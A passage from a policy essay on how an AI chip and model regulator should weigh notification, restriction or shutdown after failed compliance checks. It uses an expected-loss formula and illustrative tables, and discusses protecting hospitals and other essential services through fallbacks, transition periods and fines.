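Nuclear engineers have worried about common-cause failures since the 1960s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that these failures are a significant reason why reactors' safety systems are sometimes unavailable, because they defeat the built-in backups. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), digital backups may fail together if they have identical designs, run copies of the same software, or share resources such as a network or power supply. The safety system may then fail to act when it should, or act when nothing is wrong. The usual remedy is diversity, such as the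 NRC's requirement that a reactor have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different principles.

A chip regulator should apply the same test by asking whether a single broken cable, stolen key, software bug or careless employee could make two of its checks give the wrong result.

Cheats can exploit shared weaknesses too, since a chip's stolen secret key might pass both the location query and the licence renewal. Inspections are harder to fake, but people try. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

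Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm people's identities against a list sent in advance and check that the equipment runs. They also suggest verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. That would expose an empty case with a sticker on it, but the check may depend on the same secret key as the location query, so it may not be fully independent. The physical fingerprint Tee and Happel propose would be better if it can be made to work at scale.

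### Comparing the expected losses

Even a good estimate of the chance of a breach doesn't settle the response, because the official must also consider the damage on each side. One way to compare the options is to calculate the expected loss from each and choose the lowest:

expected loss = (1 − *e*)*pH* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the holder has committed a breach, *H* is the harm at stake if there was a breach, *e* is the share of that harm the response prevents, and *C* is the harm done by the outage the response causes. *H* and *C* must be in the same units, such as dollars, lives or points on a scale.

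Suppose a single location check has failed, so *p* is 0.32, and *H* is 100. Notification prevents 20 per cent of the harm, restriction 70 per cent and shutdown all of it. Notification's figure is low because it leaves enforcement to somebody else. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes chips that would enforce location limits themselves, makes the same point about existing location schemes.

| Illustrative values | Notification | Graduated restriction | Hard shutdown |
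|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Expected harm remaining | 25.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Outage cost (*C*), essential service | 0.5 | 5 | 40 |
| **Expected loss, essential service** | 26.1 | **14.6** | 40 |
| Outage cost (*C*), training cluster | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected loss, training cluster** | 25.7 | 10.6 | **2** |

The regulator should restrict the essential service and shut down the training cluster, although the evidence against them is the same.

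The essential service in the table is large, such as a data centre that serves hundreds of hospitals and could do as much harm as the cluster if misused. If *H* is only 1 for the single hospital with 16 chips, the expected losses are 0.8 for notification, 5.1 for restriction and 40 for shutdown, so the regulator should send a notification letter.

Now suppose two independent checks have failed, so *p* is 0.94, and new intelligence raises *H* to 300. For the large essential service, the losses become 226 for notification, 90 for restriction and 40 for shutdown, so the regulator should shut it down too. Restriction would still have been slightly better than shutdown if either the evidence had become stronger or the danger had grown, but not both.

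A regulator can reach the same answers more quickly by checking whether the extra harm a harsher response prevents exceeds the extra outage it causes. For the essential service, restriction is better than notification once *pH* exceeds 9, and shutdown is better than restriction once *pH* exceeds about 117. For the training cluster, the thresholds are 1.8 and 3.3. A regulator could publish thresholds like these in advance, so that an official would only have to judge which side of them a case falls on.

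*H* should include only the harm that the response could affect. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that attackers could get the same help from weaker models. If so, leaving Fable 5 running added little harm, even if the help was dangerous. Much of the argument between Anthropic and the government was about the size of *H*, but neither side published an estimate.

### What the formula leaves out

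The formula does not account for time. The cluster needs about four weeks to perform 10^25 operations. If harm builds up evenly over that time, a report that leads to action after 22 days prevents about a fifth of it, which is the value assumed for notification. A report that leads to action within a day prevents 96 per cent. The expected loss from notification then falls to about 1.2, below the 2 for shutdown. An agency that could settle a case in a day would hardly ever need to shut down a cluster before investigating, which is a strong argument for hiring investigators.

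Harm may not build up evenly over time, however. A half-trained model may be harmless until its owner copies it elsewhere and finishes training it. Misuse of a hosted model may be over before anyone reads a report of it.

Judging each case in isolation also ignores that companies watch how the regulator treats others. If the regulator never shuts down essential services, some companies will take more risks. The size of this effect is very uncertain. The National Research Council thought screening probably deters some wrongdoing, but was struck by how little evidence there was about what makes deterrence work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the people most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to respond to sanctions.

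The Council also suggested that a screening test deters more when people don't know exactly how strict it is. That conflicts with the case for publishing the grounds for a shutdown. A reasonable compromise is to publish what counts as a breach and the consequences, but keep the timing of inspections and return requests random.

Comparing expected losses also treats all losses as interchangeable. A company can make up a lost week of training, but nobody can reverse a patient's death or retrieve a dangerous model that thieves have copied. When one response risks an irreversible loss and another does not, the regulator should accept a somewhat higher expected loss to avoid it. This favours stopping the training cluster, which can restart from a saved copy, and restricting the hospitals' model rather than withdrawing it. This rule doesn't help when both mistakes are irreversible, as when hospitals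 need a model that is also helping someone build a weapon.

The most serious objection is that officials would be guessing the inputs. The National Research Council considered this kind of calculation for polygraph screening and advised against basing policy on it. It found that many of the estimates were too weak and that there was no scientific basis for comparing things like staff morale and the chance of catching a spy on one scale. Deaths in hospitals and the spread of dangerous models are at least as hard to compare.

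That is a good reason not to trust the second digit of any answer, but the calculation can still be useful because quite different estimates often lead to the same response. With *p* at 0.32, restriction is best for the essential service whenever *H* is between about 28 and 365, and shutdown is best for the training cluster whenever *H* is above about 10. Two officials whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold may therefore still choose the same response. If they choose different ones, they can use the calculation to find which estimate accounts for the difference.

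The formula is also easy to abuse. An official who wants to shut down a company can claim that the harm at stake, *H*, is enormous, and a large enough *H* will justify shutdown on almost no evidence. Officials should have to record their estimates before acting, and an independent reviewer should compare them with those used in earlier cases.

### Should essential services be exempt?

The simplest way to protect a hospital would be to exempt any system it relies on from restriction and shutdown. This would prevent outages caused by enforcement and let hospitals adopt AI without worrying about disputes between their suppliers and a regulator. The example with one location check produced about two false alarms for every diverted chip, so a blanket shutdown rule would mostly hurt the innocent.

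But the exemption would also protect the supplier. Suppose the owner of the 10,000-chip training cluster moves a large hospital network's software onto the same machines. The harm at stake is still 100, but shutting down the cluster would now incur the outage costs of both uses.

| Illustrative values | Notification | Graduated restriction | Hard shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, cluster alone | 25.7 | 10.6 | **2** |
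| Expected loss, cluster that also runs the hospital software | 26.2 | **15.6** | 42 |

By taking on one customer, the owner has changed the best response from shutdown to restriction and raised the expected harm of a breach from 0 to 9.6. Under this formula, a company therefore benefits from embedding itself in essential services even if the law contains no exemption. An exemption would be worse still, because it would rule out restriction too.

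A company that understood this might offer hospitals very low prices, discourage them from keeping a second supplier, and spread the hospitals' work across all its machines. Each step would make a shutdown more disruptive and so less likely. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do the same things, so a regulator could rarely prove the motive. There isn't yet any evidence of companies doing this to avoid AI enforcement, but the incentive is strong enough that a regulator should plan for it.

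It would be better to protect an essential task than the whole company that runs it. If the hospital software has its own servers and accounts, the regulator can stop the training and leave the software running, and the outage cost of a shutdown falls back to about 2. A licence for a large cluster should therefore require the holder to keep essential work separate, and to prove that it is separate by switching off everything else during a test. This would waste some capacity, because the owner couldn't use idle hospital servers for training.

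Separation doesn't help when the hospital's own model or supplier is the problem. In those cases, a regulator has three main ways to protect the service without permanently shielding its supplier from enforcement.

### A tested fallback as a licence condition

The first is to require a working fallback before anyone relies on the system. If a fallback reduced the cost of shutting down the large essential service from 40 to 10, shutdown would become the best response even at *p* = 0.32, since restriction would still cost 14.6. A good fallback protects patients and makes the regulator's threat of shutdown credible to suppliers.

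Security agencies already recommend much of this. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, covers AI in the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water plants. The agencies advise operators to make sure they can revert from AI to conventional automation or manual control, to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they do so, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace it. They also advise operators to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. The advice is voluntary and mainly concerns malfunctioning AI, but the same fallback would work when a regulator withdraws the AI.

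The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes something similar compulsory for banks and other financial firms. They must have plans for leaving an important technology supplier and make sure that those plans are "sufficiently tested", according to the text reproduced by Unified Compliance. As a last resort, authorities can order the firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, partly or completely, until the risks have been dealt with (Advisera's *Article 42* reproduces that provision). By then, the firms should have a tested plan for coping without the supplier.

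An AI regulator would find this harder, because it licenses chips and models and has no authority over hospitals. It could instead put the duty on suppliers, by letting a licensed provider sell to an essential service only if that service had passed a fallback test in the past year. A hospital, for example, would turn the AI off for a busy shift and record how many urgent scans its staff read in time. The fallback should share no data centre, licence issuer or network with the AI.

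This condition has two problems. First, small hospitals may not have enough radiologists to pass, and barring them from AI could do more harm than the outage it was meant to prevent. The regulator could require providers to pay for a shared pool of on-call radiologists, but this would raise prices, and the pool would be overwhelmed if many hospitals needed it at once. Second, a supplier benefits when its customers have no fallback, because the regulator is then reluctant to act. The regulator should treat a missed test as a breach by the supplier, with its own fine, and stop the supplier from taking on new essential customers until the test is done.

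### Time limits and fines

The second way is to let the service continue for a fixed period after a breach, long enough for its users to switch to an alternative. EU law again provides a precedent, as it requires contracts for important financial services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service, to reduce the risk of disruption. For a hospital's AI, 30 days might be enough if the fallback has been tested. The supplier should not be allowed to add customers or new uses during that time.

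A time limit weakens the reward for embedding, because the supplier gains only a month of protection. But it works only if the regulator will enforce it. If the 30 days end and half the hospitals aren't ready, most officials will extend the deadline, and suppliers will learn to expect this. Extensions should therefore require written reasons, as they do for failing American banks, and the supplier should hand over any profit it makes from the service in the meantime. The transition should be much shorter, or skipped, when the danger is severe, such as when a model is attacking computer networks.

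The third way is to punish the company without interrupting the service. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could fine a company after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, they would have to consider how serious the violation was, how far the company was to blame, its record, its efforts to comply and whether it reported itself. Small violations and technical defects wouldn't count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them, which is a sensible way to handle problems such as an expired form.

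The size of the fine matters, as it does for smugglers, because a company will weigh it against the chance of being caught. But a fine large enough to bankrupt a provider would cause the outage it was meant to avoid, unless a special administrator kept the service running.

Fines also leave the danger in place, because they don't repair failed safeguards. A fine can therefore replace a shutdown only if the breach has ended or a restriction has contained it. If a supplier sold access to a banned customer, blocking that customer and fining the supplier is probably enough, but that response isn't enough for a model that anybody can jailbreak.

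### A response for each kind of failed check

The type of failed check is a rough guide to *p*, the chance of a breach. After an administrative lapse, *p* is usually low. If it is 1 per cent and *H* is 100, notification is the best first response even for the training cluster. Missing evidence may justify a value close to the 32 per cent in the example, or a lower one if thousands of unrelated holders fail in the same hour. Signs of tampering justify a higher value, particularly if several machines show them, and a confirmed breach puts *p* close to 100 per cent.

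In the table below, "essential service" means one large enough that its misuse would be a serious danger. For a single hospital with 16 chips, notification is the right first response to everything except a confirmed breach. Ordinary business uses fall between the two groups, and the authority should treat them more like the cluster as their number of chips grows. The deadlines are illustrative and assume that the authority can reach the operator and that the operator will obey.

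| Failed check | Use | First response | Deadline | Next step if the holder misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative lapse | Essential service | Notify, and keep issuing short licences | 30 days to correct the paperwork | Fine the supplier and bar it from adding customers |
| Administrative lapse | Training cluster | Notify | 1 day to renew | Pause training until the holder renews |
| Missing evidence | Essential service | Restrict to essential tasks, unless the cause looks like a shared fault | 48 hours to return sample chips or show them on video | Inspect within a week and prepare the fallback |
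| Missing evidence | Training cluster | Save a copy of the model and stop training | 48 hours to return sample chips | Inspect the site and keep the cluster off until the chips are found |
| Signs of tampering | Essential service | Restrict to essential tasks | 3 days to admit an inspector | Move to the fallback and replace the suspect chips |
| Signs of tampering | Training cluster | Shut down | 2 days to admit an inspector | Begin a formal investigation and refuse new chips |
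| Confirmed breach, limited danger | Essential service | Restrict to essential tasks and fine the supplier | 30 days for users to move to a fallback | Shut down, or appoint an administrator if users still can't move |
| Confirmed breach, severe danger | Essential service | Start the fallback and shut down | Hours, with independent review within 2 days | Restore listed tasks first, once testers have failed to defeat the repair |
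| Confirmed breach | Training cluster | Shut down | 14 days for the holder to answer the case | Revoke the licence and refer the case to prosecutors |
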